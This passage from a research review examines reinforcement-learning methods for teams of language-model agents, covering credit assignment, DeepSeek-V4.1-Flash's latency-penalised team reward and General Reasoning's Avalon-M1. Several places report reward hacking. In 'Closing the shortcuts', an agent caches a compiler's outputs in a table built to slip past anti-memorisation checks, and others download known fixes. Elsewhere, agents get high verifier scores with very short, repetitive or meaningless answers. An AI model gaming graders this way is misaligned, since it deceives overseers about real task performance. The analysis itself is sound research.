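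On long planning tasks, the trained teams scored 96.0–99.5%, compared with 14.0–47.0% for a single agent trained with reinforcement learning. Average gains were 3.87–7.62 points on coding and 9.0–17.93 on mathematics. These gains are very large for models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but the comparison changes both the team and the credit method. The method also needs a score for every action, which is easy to get in a puzzle but hard for a message midway through a research project.

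A cleaner test of finer credit comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. Their agents must choose the best of four options from a table of ratings, and each agent sees only part of the table. A program can calculate how likely each option is to be the best, given what an agent knows. The value of a message is the amount by which it reduces

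team surprisal = −Σ log₂ P_i(correct option)

where P_i is the probability based on agent i's information. If a message raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates, it is worth 2 bits. Repeating something everyone knows is worth nothing, and a lucky invention earns no reward because the sender must have evidence for it.

Chen and colleagues trained three small models this way, and trained the same models in the same environment on the team's final result alone. They then tested both versions on seven unfamiliar tasks, including the collaboration-tax puzzles. Training on the final result alone raised scores by an average of 0.2 to 1.6 points per task, depending on the model, while training on rewards for messages and for each agent's private answers raised them by 3.5 to 4.6 points. So accurate, detailed credit can teach habits that carry over to other tasks. Nobody can calculate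 the value of a message so exactly outside a toy problem, but developers can train agents in the toy problem and use them elsewhere, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Training together or one role at a time

Giving each role separate credit is worthwhile only if agents should learn together. Park, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *MAPoRL* that they should, because an agent that trains with a fixed partner may learn not to cooperate.

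Their argument rests on a simple game with two turns. In the first turn, each agent either contributes to a joint solution or works alone. Contributing pays less at first, but if both agents do it, each gets a reward of 1 in the second turn. Suppose contributing pays 0.3 and working alone pays 0.5 per turn. If the partner contributes with probability p, the expected totals are

contribute: 0.3 + p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.8 + 0.5p

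work alone: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

Contributing is better than working alone only if the partner contributes at least 40% of the time. An agent training with a fixed partner that contributes 30% of the time will therefore learn to work alone. Two agents that adapt to each other can instead settle on contributing, which gives each of them a reward of 1.3. Park and colleagues also analyzed longer games of 10 and 20 turns, where the best response to a fixed partner was often not to cooperate, even when the partner cooperated 50–70% of the time.

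Park and colleagues then trained language models to debate. Each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own. A verifier, a model trained to estimate whether an answer is correct, scores every answer. One version of the reward also counts an answer's influence on later answers. If an agent's first answer scores 0.2 and the team's average scores in the next two turns are 0.8 and 0.9, the reward for the first answer is (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 ≈ 0.63. A wrong answer can therefore still earn credit for helping the other agents.

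Models trained on a language-reasoning dataset improved their accuracy on school mathematics from 67.7% to 72.0% over three turns of debate, while untrained models fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. Trained agents were no better when they answered alone, so they had learned something about using other agents' answers. Supervised training on 1,280 successful debates made the models worse.

However, these experiments compare trained teams only with untrained and supervised ones, not with agents trained with the same rewards alongside a frozen partner. The case for training together therefore still depends on the game. The prompts also showed each agent the verifier's score for every earlier answer, so the agents may have partly just learned to follow the highest score.

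*When Does Specialist RL Help a Small-Model Multi-Agent Pipeline?* (Karabiyik, 2026), a Stanford course project, provides some evidence against joint training. Its pipeline uses five agents to answer questions about long documents. An orchestrator divides up the work, an extractor, a calculator and a reasoner do the parts, and a synthesizer writes the answer. After supervised training, the pipeline got 46% of a set of financial questions right. Joint reinforcement learning lowered this to 38% with shared credit and 42% with separate credit. Training only the extractor raised it to 56%.

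These scores are very weak evidence by themselves. The test had 50 questions, so 38%, 42% and 46% are 19, 21 and 23 correct answers, and the standard error of each score is about 7 percentage points. The project also used small models and only one answer per question. Its results can't establish that joint training is worse than supervised training, or that separate credit is better than shared credit.

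The result is a little more credible because Wu and colleagues found something similar in a much larger study. Joint training with shared credit scored 71.00% there, against 72.50% for supervised training, though that difference is small too. Still, a developer with a well-trained supervised team should not assume that rewarding every agent for the final answer will improve the team.

Karabiyik found that improving one role alone can make the whole pipeline less accurate. On 100 medical questions, training the extractor raised its reward from 0.39 to 0.53 but lowered the pipeline's accuracy from 66% to 57%. The synthesizer had learned to read the old extractor's reports, and the new ones looked different. Retraining the synthesizer on the new reports brought accuracy back to 63%, and a larger round of retraining brought it to 67%. When a stronger model served as both orchestrator and synthesizer,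 accuracy was higher with the new extractor (74%) than with the old one (70%).

The fall, the recovery and the result with a stronger reader all fit the same explanation, and together they support it better than any one of them would alone. But the synthesizer might also have improved with further training on the old reports, which wasn't tested. If the explanation is right, it would also matter for other partly trained teams. For example, a coordinator trained with frozen subagents, as in Kimi's swarm, could face the same mismatch if its developer replaced the subagents with a newer model.

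Joint training avoids this mismatch in principle, since each agent always reads its teammates' current work. Karabiyik's cheaper remedy is to train the weakest role with reinforcement learning and then retrain whichever agent reads its output. This may be enough for a fixed pipeline, where it is clear who reads what, but it would be much harder in a team where any agent can message any other.

### What finer credit costs

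Separate averages for each agent add almost no overhead, so there is little reason not to use them, especially when agents have separate weights. The other methods need a better justification.

MultiAgent-OPD needs an extra training run to produce its teacher, and the teacher then has to process everything the searchers write. The method also requires roles that an agent can learn without the team, such as searching. It doesn't suit an agent that decides when the team should stop, because that agent has nothing to practise on alone.

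LEAD-RL's judge may require more computation. It reads up to 24,000 characters per report, or roughly 30,000 tokens for five reports, while the trained team uses about 337,000 tokens on a question. But DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and Ling only 5.1 billion, so judging could add nearly as much computation as running the agents, not counting the updates to the weights. In the simple model of a shared reward, perfect credit divides the number of attempts by the size of the team. A judge that doubled the computation per attempt could therefore still reduce the total for a team of nine, even with imperfect labels, but for a team of two it could at best leave the total unchanged.

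The judge must also be good enough to trust. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a team with a small judge did worse than a trained searcher and answerer with no leader, while Wu and colleagues had some success with a large judge that could see the correct answer. Their judge also has less power, since it can only block part of the team's reward and can't create a new one for agents to pursue. Park and colleagues had to add penalties because their agents learned to get high scores from the verifier with very short answers, repeated words and, on one dataset, meaningless text.

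For now, the extra work of assigning separate credit is justified mainly where a shared reward has visibly failed and someone can check a role's work separately. The clearest case is searchers that stop searching. Separate credit is harder to defend as a default, because the two full systems beat their best simpler versions by 2.61 points and 1 point, neither study compares methods using equal training resources, and Zarov and colleagues successfully trained teams of up to nine agents without separate credit.

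## DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: team training in a released model

DeepSeek trained agents to work together on long programming tasks, with a reward that penalises slow teams. The experiments used V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek released on September 10. DeepSeek's (2026) announcement credits larger-scale reinforcement learning but does not mention teams. Anyone can download, modify and run the model, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. It is less clear whether the downloadable weights include the team training.

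### Teammates, mailbox and task board

Agent Team is a mode of DeepSeek's open-source harness, DeepSeek Harness. A lead agent creates named teammates and gives each one a task. A teammate starts either with no history or with a copy of the lead's completed turns. The copy saves the lead from explaining the background but fills part of the teammate's context.

Kimi's subagents each return one message to the coordinator. DeepSeek's teammates can also write to each other, and they remain available for more work after finishing a task. Each teammate has a mailbox, and a new message reaches it before its next step if it is busy or wakes it if it is idle. A shared task board lists who owns each task, which tasks must finish first and which files each agent expects to change.

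All the agents edit the same copy of the code, so they see each other's changes immediately. They don't have to merge separate versions at the end, but they can interfere with each other's edits. According to Tenten's *DeepSeek Harness Lets the Model Write Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), the board warns about overlapping files but doesn't lock them. Only the lead can interrupt a teammate, and the lead reviews and tests the combined code before submitting it.

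### A reward that counts waiting time

The training reward described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* has three parts:

reward = task performance + collaboration bonus − penalty on derived latency

The bonus rewards agents for delegating work and messaging each other. It serves the same purpose as Moonshot's bonus for creating subagents, but DeepSeek does not say whether, like Moonshot, it reduced the bonus to zero during training.

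Derived latency is the time a run would take at fixed token speeds, counted along the longest chain of dependent events. An event might be writing a plan, sending a message or running a test. Each event can start once everything it depends on has finished:

finish time = latest finish time among the events it depends on + its own duration

duration = tokens read / reading speed + tokens written / writing speed + measured tool time

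The derived latency is the finish time of the last event. Measuring actual elapsed time would be less fair, because the same run takes longer on a busy server, and DeepSeek's training system also pauses unfinished runs when it updates the weights.

Suppose a program has three modules: a parser, a database and an interface. The model writes 50 tokens per second, and reading is fast enough to ignore. A single agent writes 36,000 tokens and runs one 60-second test, so it takes 36,000/50 + 60 = 780 seconds. In a team, the agent writing the interface has to wait for the agent writing the parser to send a message explaining how the parser will work.

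| Event | Tokens written | Starts | Finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead plans and assigns the work | 4,000 | 0 s | 80 s |
| Parser agent designs the parser and describes it to the interface agent | 4,000 | 80 s | 160 s |
| Parser agent writes the rest | 9,000 | 160 s | 340 s |
| Database agent writes its module | 13,000 | 80 s | 340 s |
| Interface agent writes its module | 7,000 | 160 s | 300 s |
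| Lead runs the test | 0 | 340 s | 400 s |
| Lead reviews and corrects the code | 5,000 | 400 s | 500 s |

The team writes 42,000 tokens, 17% more than the single agent, but finishes 36% sooner. If the parser agent sent its message only after finishing its whole module, the interface agent would work from 340 to 480 seconds and the team would need 640 seconds. The team would write the same number of tokens but finish 140 seconds later.

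Kimi's critical-steps measure would miss some of this because it counts short and long steps equally and cannot represent one teammate starting halfway through another's work.

The penalty can make a team worth training even if it is no more accurate than a single agent. If success is worth 1 and every 100 seconds subtracts 0.05, a successful single agent gets a reward of 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 and a successful team gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, before any collaboration bonus. But if the single agent succeeds 90% of the time and the team only 80%, the single agent averages 0.51 and the team 0.55. The update would favour the less accurate team, so too large a penalty can teach the model to give up accuracy for speed. DeepSeek does not publish the size of its penalty.

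Work outside the longest chain does not raise the derived latency. In the example, the interface agent finishes 40 seconds before the test starts, so it could write another 2,000 tokens without affecting latency. If those tokens were pointless messages, they might even earn the collaboration bonus. DeepSeek's ordinary reinforcement learning penalizes reasoning tokens, but less when the user asks for more thorough reasoning. The company does not list such a penalty in the team reward.

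### Why speed is an incentive for joint training

A single agent writes its tokens one after another, so on a given model and server it can finish sooner only by doing less work. A team can do the same work in parallel, which is valuable even when one agent could eventually get the same result. Better single agents may remove a team's advantage in accuracy on many tasks, but not its advantage in speed.

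Users still have to want the speed enough to pay for it. A programmer waiting for a bug fix might pay more to get it in ten minutes instead of thirty, but someone who leaves an agent running overnight has little reason to. The extra cost can also be much higher than in the example, as it was for the prompted coding teams of Samway and colleagues.

Those teams were also slower than a single agent. To save time, agents need to divide the work evenly, share information early and avoid waiting for things they don't need. The 140 seconds in the example depend on when a teammate sends a message, and a coordinator trained alone could influence the timing only through its instructions. Speed is therefore a reason to train the teammates too, if instructions don't work well enough.

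### Results on long programming tasks

DeepSeek compared teams with single agents on two benchmarks, scoring the output available at each deadline. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a working program without seeing its code, DeepSeek kept the 172 tasks whose reference solution passes at least 95% of the hidden tests. It planned three attempts at each task and counted an attempt as a success if it scored at least 95%. FrontierSWE v2 contains larger and harder software projects, and DeepSeek left out the ones that need a graphics chip. The FrontierSWE score is an average over five attempts.

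| Benchmark | Deadline | One agent | Team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 1 hour | 12.79% | 13.59% | 0.80 points |
| ProgramBench | 8 hours | 20.39% | 30.04% | 9.65 points |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 1 hour | 10.50% | 13.50% | 3.00 points |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 20 hours | 28.20% | 32.90% | 4.70 points |

The team was ahead at every deadline on both benchmarks. At the one-hour deadline on ProgramBench, it led by only about four successes in 516 attempts, which could easily be chance. At eight hours it led by about 50, too many to dismiss as chance. The team's score peaked at eight hours, although deadlines went up to 12.

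DeepSeek calls these results preliminary. It compared the best team set-up it had observed with the best single-agent set-up available. This avoids favouring teams by giving the single agent a poor harness, but the best of several scores is likely to be partly luck. If DeepSeek tried ten equally good team set-ups, and chance moved each score by about 2 points (the standard error for 516 independent attempts at a 30% success rate), the best score would be about 3 points too high on average (1.54 × 2). That is too little to explain the gap at eight hours on ProgramBench, but similar luck could account for much of the gap on FrontierSWE v2.

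The larger problem is that a team can use several times as many tokens as one agent by the same deadline. If two separate agents each succeed 20.39% of the time, at least one succeeds in up to 1 − (1 − 0.2039)² ≈ 37% of cases, which is more than the team's 30.04%. The true figure is probably lower because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Someone would also need a way to recognise the better program. DeepSeek planned three single-agent attempts per task, which is enough to calculate how often at least one of two attempts succeeds, but it reports only how often individual attempts succeeded.

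The results also don't show how much the training helped. Samway and colleagues' prompted teams also beat a single agent on ProgramBench, so some or all of DeepSeek's gain could come from using a team. To separate the effect of training from the effect of using a team, DeepSeek would need to run the same team with the model from before team training, using the same number of tokens. Testing each version as a single agent would also help, since practice on team tasks might simply have made the model a better programmer.

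A single agent with a better model can still outperform a team. In DeepSeek's main evaluation, a single Claude Opus 5 agent scored 37.0% on ProgramBench, compared with the team's 30.04%, though differences in the tasks and time limits make the comparison rough.

### How much the harness matters

DeepSeek also ran the model as a single agent in eight harness set-ups, with the same weights and tasks each time. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench test programming agents.

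| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, minimal tools | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, standard tools | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, tools called from programs | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The model works reasonably well in all the harnesses, perhaps because DeepSeek trained it in several. But changing the harness alone moves the DeepSWE score by up to 8.7 points, nearly as much as the team's lead after eight hours on ProgramBench. The two harnesses that give the agent a single command-line tool do best, and DeepSeek's standard set-up, which starts with 26 tools, does worse than its minimal one on both tests. A team harness adds more tools, so its benefits and drawbacks need to be measured separately from those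 of training.

None of the eight set-ups uses Agent Team. A model that has learned to use one mailbox and task board may cooperate less well through different tools. DeepSeek's experience with single agents suggests that training teams in many harnesses would help, but this would add to the already high cost of team training.

### A fairer baseline on eight tasks

Wang and colleagues later tested V4.1-Flash in teams against separate agents. They ran ten teams of ten and about 100 separate agents on each of eight tasks. Agents had 12 hours, or six on the browser task, and the researchers compared the best score from each group.

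| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Locating a source of groundwater pollution | Teams ahead at every budget |
| Speeding up an attention layer | Teams ahead at every budget |
| Speeding up an image model | Teams ahead by 11% with 10 agents and 2% with 100 |
| Formalising a mathematical proof | Separate agents ahead by about one point at every budget |
| Exploiting a browser | Separate agents ahead until both reached the maximum score |
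| Classifying nodes in a graph | Tie |
| Balancing the load of a large model | Tie |
| Designing a stiff structure | Tie |

With 100 agents, the teams won three tasks, lost one and tied four. Two results need some caution. On the attention task, one team scored 31.8, far above every other run, which greatly raised the teams' best score. On the load-balancing task, a turn limit stopped the separate agents after about eight hours, which should have helped the teams, but they only tied.

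These results are much weaker than those in DeepSeek's own tests, partly because some of the tasks were easy for the model alone. The smaller Qwen model gained more from cooperation in the same kind of team. So the test provides no evidence that V4.1-Flash is unusually good at teamwork in general.

But Wang and colleagues ran the model in the Codex harness, with a shared forum but no lead, task board or shared code, so their experiment did not test Agent Team. Any skills the model had learned for Agent Team might not have carried over. The experiment also measured the best score after a fixed time, so it could not show whether a trained team reaches the same result sooner, which the latency penalty rewards.

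### What DeepSeek has not disclosed

DeepSeek describes the team training in one paragraph, which leaves out several facts that matter for judging it:

- **Which agents learned.** The updates may have used every agent's tokens or only the lead's. DeepSeek also doesn't say whether the teammates ran on the weights being trained or on a frozen copy, as Kimi's subagents did. If only the lead's tokens counted and the teammates were frozen, the training was not end to end.
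- **How it assigned credit.** All agents may have received one shared advantage, or each role may have had its own.
- **How much training there was.** DeepSeek gives no number of attempts, team size or amount of computation, and does not describe the tasks. The training tasks could have been much shorter than the 20-hour tests.
- **Whether the released weights include it.** In the last stage of training, the model learned to imitate more than 40 teacher models. DeepSeek does not say whether a team-trained model was one of them, or whether the team experiments used the released weights.

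Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps because the model and harness are public. They could run Agent Team with a fixed number of tokens and compare it with separate agents, but they could not isolate the effect of team training without a version of the model from just before it. Users have to turn Agent Team on, and DeepSeek still labels it experimental on its product page.

V4.1-Flash might therefore already meet the lowest of the three thresholds, the release of a jointly trained model for general work. DeepSeek's account is consistent with that, but also with DeepSeek having trained only the coordinator, or having run a separate experiment that never reached the released weights.

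## Avalon-M1: one shared reward for up to nine agents

General Reasoning, a London company that specialises in reinforcement learning, trained teams of up to nine agents on one shared reward and published a far fuller account than DeepSeek's single paragraph. One model, Avalon-M1-Mini, plays both a chief executive (CEO) and the specialists the CEO hires. Zarov and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning from collective rewards. It does not work out which agent earned the reward.

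### One attempt, step by step

1. The harness gives the CEO a task and a hiring budget of zero to eight specialists. With a budget of zero, the CEO works alone.
2. The CEO writes a plan, decides how many specialists to hire and describes each one's role, such as "Data Engineer". It can hire and fire throughout the attempt.
3. The agents work at the same time, usually on shared files. They post to topic channels, message each other directly and keep longer documents in an archive. Each agent chooses whether to receive a channel's posts in full, as short previews or not at all. It can also read everything a teammate has read or written.
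4. The attempt ends when the task's own software ends it, the CEO gives a final answer or time runs out.
5. The trainer adds up the rewards of all the agents and compares the total with those of 15 other attempts at the same problem.
6. Every token that any of the agents wrote gets the resulting advantage.

The team's reward is

R = Σₖ Σₜ rₖ,ₜ

where rₖ,ₜ is the reward that agent k receives at token t. Most of these terms are zero, because rewards come only with certain tool calls, such as one that runs the official tests.

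Summing the agents' rewards can favour large teams if more agents collect more rewards. The tasks that involve building software from scratch avoid this with a telescoping reward, which counts only new progress. If one agent raises the number of passing tests from 0 to 300 and a teammate then raises it to 450, they receive 300 and 150, for a total of 450 that doesn't depend on the size of the team.

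Each token then contributes the following to the update:

A × min(p_now / p_then, 5) × gradient of log p_now

Here p_then is the token's probability when the model wrote it, and p_now is its probability under the current weights. The ratio corrects for changes to the model since the attempt began, and the cap of 5 stops a few tokens from dominating the update.

The training signal is not perfectly uniform. Turns with malformed or failed tool calls get small penalties of their own. Trading and betting tasks also use a different advantage, though still one number per attempt:

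A = (1/β) × (W^β / mean of W^β − 1)

W is the factor by which the team multiplied its money, and β is 0.2582. This formula limits the worst advantage to −1/β ≈ −3.87 before a final scaling, whereas an advantage based on the logarithm of W would be minus infinity for a bankrupt team.

### Making parallel work pay

A shared reward gives the CEO no particular reason to hire anyone. As Moonshot found with Kimi, a model that is bad at delegating may learn to do everything alone. Zarov and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for every unused place in the hiring budget:

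penalty = w × (budget − number of specialists hired)

The weight w depends on the scale of the task's rewards. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, w is 0.02 and the budget is eight specialists. A team with five specialists that scores 0.60 gets 0.60 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.54, while a full team that scores 0.56 gets 0.56. The update favours the full team although it did worse. Moonshot reduced its bonus for delegation to zero during training, but Zarov and colleagues do not mention phasing out their penalty, so the model may have learned to use more agents than a task needs.

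The penalty makes the CEO hire specialists, and a time limit gives it a reason to use them well. Suppose a single agent gets 40 more tests passing every hour. A team of four specialists plans for half an hour, and then each one gets 25 more tests passing per hour.

| Time limit | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 tests | 0 tests |
| 2 hours | 80 tests | 150 tests |
| 5 hours | 200 tests | 450 tests |

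The limit, measured in derived latency, started at 2 hours and rose steadily to just over 5 hours by the last update. A longer limit gives teams more opportunity to make up the time they spent planning.

A time limit encourages speed less than DeepSeek's latency penalty does, because two attempts that earn the same reward before the deadline count equally, even if one finishes an hour earlier. In a typical update, 35–50% of attempts ran until the limit.

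Stopping an attempt early is useful for training only if the unfinished work can be scored. If a software project earned a reward only when complete, most of the 16 attempts might score zero at the deadline, leaving nothing to compare. Zarov and colleagues therefore favoured tasks with an "anytime return", such as the share of tests passed, the change in a portfolio's value or the points in a game. Such scores make long attempts much easier to learn from, but developers cannot easily create them for work whose value appears only at the end.

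### Up to 14,400 attempts per update

Training lasted 200 updates and drew on 147 environments, each a family of tasks with its own tools and grader. Each update used 200 problems at first and up to 900 later, with 16 attempts at each:

200 × 16 = 3,200 attempts

900 × 16 = 14,400 attempts

The whole run therefore included between 640,000 and 2.9 million attempts. With 4.5 times as many attempts per update, the noise in the average falls by a factor of √4.5 ≈ 2.1.

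Zarov and colleagues do not give the cost, but they put their reinforcement learning at several orders of magnitude less computation than frontier companies use. Several choices made a run like this affordable for a small company:

- They started from an open model by NVIDIA, so they did not have to pay for pre-training. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on only 38,374 examples from another open model, GLM-5.2.
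- The model has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token.
- The same graphics chips generate the attempts and update the weights, using one copy of the model. Generation stops during an update, but the agents' programs and web requests keep running.
- The trainer spends more attempts on environments where scores are changing.

The last of these gives each environment a sampling probability proportional to exp(|g|/0.1), where g is the recent trend in its reward, measured in standard deviations per update. An environment with a trend of 0.2 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reward has levelled off. Because the formula uses the absolute value of g, the model also gets more practice in environments where it is getting worse. Within an environment, the trainer is more likely to choose problems whose previous attempts earned very different rewards.

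Team attempts also used fewer tokens than the number of agents suggests. About 20% of attempts used a single agent, and these used about 10% of the training tokens. A team attempt therefore used on average (90/80) / (10/20) = 2.25 times as many tokens as a solo attempt, far less than nine times. Many teams had fewer than nine agents, the agents spent some time waiting, and all agents had the same time limit. At these rates, a run using only single agents could have made about twice as many attempts with the same number of tokens.

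Long attempts still caused staleness, because the weights changed while teams were working. In their conference talk *Scaling to Long Horizons*, General Reasoning's founders, Taylor and Taylor (2026), said that in their experience a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. The company set no limit on the lag for Avalon-M1.

### Closing the shortcuts

Zarov and colleagues also put much of their work into repairing the environments, making 305 fixes across 114 sets of environment code. They made many of these fixes after agents had found a way to score without doing the task. In 60 environments, error messages or other feedback revealed part of the correct answer.

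In one task, agents had to write a C compiler. One agent ran an existing compiler on the practice programs and stored the results in a table. The environment used test programs with renamed variables and different spacing to catch such tables, but the agent had designed its table to ignore those changes. The agent scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

Blocking one shortcut often led agents to another. After engineers removed the solutions from the history of some software projects, 24 of 66 attempts downloaded the original code or its fix from the internet. These attempts averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

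Such failures occur with single agents too, but shared credit can spread them. If one member's shortcut raises the team's reward, the update also reinforces whatever its teammates were doing. In 24 environments, engineers also had to fix faults specific to teams, which arose when agents used the same files, counters or graders at once.

### Better than one agent, but not by much at equal tokens

Training raised the average score on 16 benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average combines single agents with teams that could add two, four or eight specialists, so part of the gain may come from better individual work. Scores improved on 12 of the 16, with some of the largest gains in financial analysis and in writing research reports.

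The clearest test of the team is to compare different ways of running the finished model. In the table below, the extended single agent could not submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire team. The eight separate agents worked without communicating, and another copy of the model chose one of their answers.

| Benchmark | One agent | One extended agent | Eight separate agents | 2 hires | 4 hires | 8 hires |
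|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| JobBench | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| DRACO-Internal | 50.5% | 56.0% | 50.4% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 57.4% |
| BrowseComp-Internal | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (Hard) | 27.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% |
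| Average of 14 benchmarks | 52.2% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 56.7% | 57.2% | 56.3% |

The first benchmark covers mathematical proofs, JobBench covers professional work, and DRACO covers research reports. With eight hires, the score rose on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and the average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. The team's advantage over separate agents was largest on JobBench, where the work can be divided into parts. Separate agents did better than the team on BrowseComp, where one lucky search can find the answer and the selector can recognise it.

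Most of the gain came from extra tokens. On the 11 benchmarks where the eight-hire team beat the single agent and Zarov and colleagues also ran the extended agent, the extended agent recovered about four fifths of the team's gain. Counting only benchmarks where the team won favors the team, though. Over all 14 benchmarks with an extended run, the extended agent recovered (55.9 − 52.2) / (56.3 − 52.2), or about nine tenths, of the gain.

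The smaller teams are better evidence that cooperation helps. Teams with two and four hires averaged slightly higher than the eight-hire team, so they also beat the extended agent, probably with fewer tokens. The differences are only about a point, and most benchmarks had just one run per task for each set-up. The model also had less practice in large teams. In the last 50 updates, only 14 of 21 long-task environments ever drew a budget of eight hires.

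Eight hires did not improve coding performance. The two lower scores in the table could be due to chance, since 27.5% and 23.5% on SWE-Bench Pro are 14 and 12 solved tasks out of 51. On ProgramBench, one agent scored 30.6% and the team scored 31.2%, which is nearly equal. Two hires did better on SWE-Bench Pro, with 18 solved tasks, but this could also be due to chance.

A lack of coding practice is an unlikely explanation, because about a third of the training environments involved software. Dividing the work may be the harder problem. In long training tasks with N specialists, lines of code grew roughly as N^0.41, so eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 for open-ended tasks and 0.31 for tasks with a fixed specification. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but the pattern suggests that extra agents help more when there are many different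 things to try.

Two models that weren't trained in this harness did worse as teams. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which comes from the same base model as Avalon, and a larger model called Inkling Small each scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks when they could hire eight specialists than when they worked alone in the same harness. Their scores fell by an average of 2.7 and 5.2 points, respectively. So providing ways to communicate isn't enough to make teams outperform a single agent, at least with models of this strength. Training evidently taught Avalon to use the tools, but it may partly have just made Avalon familiar with this particular message board.

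### The advantage in time

The team's main advantage over the extended agent is speed. The extended agent took about three times as long on average, because it had to write all its tokens one after another. On the proof problems, the extended agent took 132 minutes per problem and the team took 48. In most of the benchmarks, only 26–50% of the team's tokens were on the longest chain of dependent work.

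Separate agents also work in parallel, but they took about 1.8 times as long as the team. Each one has to do the whole task, and the selector has to wait for the slowest and then read all eight attempts. On Terminal-Bench, the separate agents took 106 minutes, compared with 32 for the team.

A user who doesn't need the extra accuracy would often still get an answer sooner from one ordinary agent. On 11 of 12 benchmarks, the eight-hire team took between 0.7 and 2.6 times as long as a single agent that could stop when it was ready. On the twelfth, HealthBench, which consists of short medical questions, the team took three times as long.

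Teams start slowly because they have to plan and hire. On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems, teams with two or four hires overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours. After 12 hours they were ahead by only 0.7 and 1.3 points, and the eight-hire team was slightly behind. In another test, with an earlier version of the model, teams and single agents had a fixed time for research and then unlimited time to write a report. Single agents did better with 3 minutes of research, and teams did better with 5, 10 or 20.

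These results fit how General Reasoning trained the model, since the deadline rewarded getting more done in the same time. They also make joint training attractive for its speed rather than for a large rise in accuracy. A developer whose customers are happy to wait could get most of the benefit by letting one agent think for longer.

### What the agents learned to do

The teams changed how they organised themselves during training, although nobody rewarded a particular structure. In environments where agents build software, the share of specialists hired as lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11%. These leads did more building than managing, and spent only 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination. The other specialists, who relied on reading the lead's work, spent 31%.

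Agents also checked each other's work more often, with the share of attempts that included such a review rising from 40% to 67%. In one proof task, a specialist relied on the false claim that colouring the numbers 1 to 5 with two colours always gives some pair of different numbers the same colour as their sum. A critic found a counterexample, with 1, 2 and 4 red and 3 and 5 blue. The team submitted another specialist's proof instead and got full marks. If that attempt scored above average, the shared credit reinforced both the false claim and the review that caught it.

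On long tasks, small teams scored best when agents spent 5–15% of their working time on coordination, and large teams scored best at 15–20%. Attempts with almost no coordination scored below average, as did those where it took more than 40% of working time. This doesn't prove that coordination caused the higher scores, because agents may also talk more when a problem is hard.

### Whether separate credit is unnecessary

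Zarov and colleagues conclude that useful organisational behaviour does not require working out each agent's contribution. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had named long-horizon credit assignment as one reason researchers had done little to extend reinforcement learning to groups of language models over many turns. Moonshot had frozen Kimi's subagents partly because of the credit assignment problem. Avalon-M1 is good evidence that a shared advantage can work for up to nine agents, on attempts that last hours.

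It worked only with large batches, however. Zarov and colleagues describe three sources of variance that make the training signal noisy:

- **Long attempts.** A single advantage can cover millions of tokens, many of them irrelevant to the result.
- **Many agents.** The advantage may be too high for some agents and too low for others, which in the simple model of a shared reward makes the signal √N times noisier at equal cost.
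- **Many environments.** Each kind of task gets only a small part of a batch. If the trainer had sampled all 147 environments equally, each would have had between one and two problems per update at the start and about six at the end.

They estimate that batches larger than 900 problems per update would still have made learning noticeably more efficient. They do not know whether the method would work for hundreds of agents. Taylor and Taylor recommend a critic for reducing noise on long tasks, but Avalon-M1's training did not use one.

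The run also did not include a version with separate credit, so it cannot show which approach is more efficient. Other results suggest that finer credit can still help a lot. *Multi-Agent AI Method Gains 20 Points Over GRPO* (Voss, 2026) reports on OPSD4MAS, which turns messages between agents into feedback on individual tokens. The method scored up to 20 percentage points higher on mathematics benchmarks than the usual group comparison. If separate credit let General Reasoning use half as many attempts, it could be well worth the trouble even though the simpler method works.

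Details of Avalon's training may also explain why its agents kept working, while the searchers in Sun and colleagues' experiments stopped searching. To discourage inaction, Avalon's trainer penalised unused hiring budgets and, in several environments, discarded attempts that earned nothing. Its tasks also gave partial scores much more often than questions with a single right answer. Shared credit may need features like these to keep agents working.

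The most important missing comparison is with a single agent trained on the same environments with the same amount of computation. The "one agent" in the results is the Avalon model, which did most of its training in teams. A model trained only to work alone would have had about twice as many attempts for the same tokens, all of them spent working alone, so it might match the team's accuracy. Zarov and colleagues say they did not have the budget for this run, and argue that teams have a clear advantage in latency either way. That is likely but not certain, because a better single agent might also need fewer tokens.

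Jha and colleagues also object that Avalon's agents can read each other's complete histories, so a gain could come from one agent effectively seeing everything rather than from good communication. They add that the experiments do not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the earlier training on examples. The rise from 46.3% to 51.8% does measure what reinforcement learning added to the overall score, but not how much it added to the difference between teams and single agents.

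### Refusing without reporting

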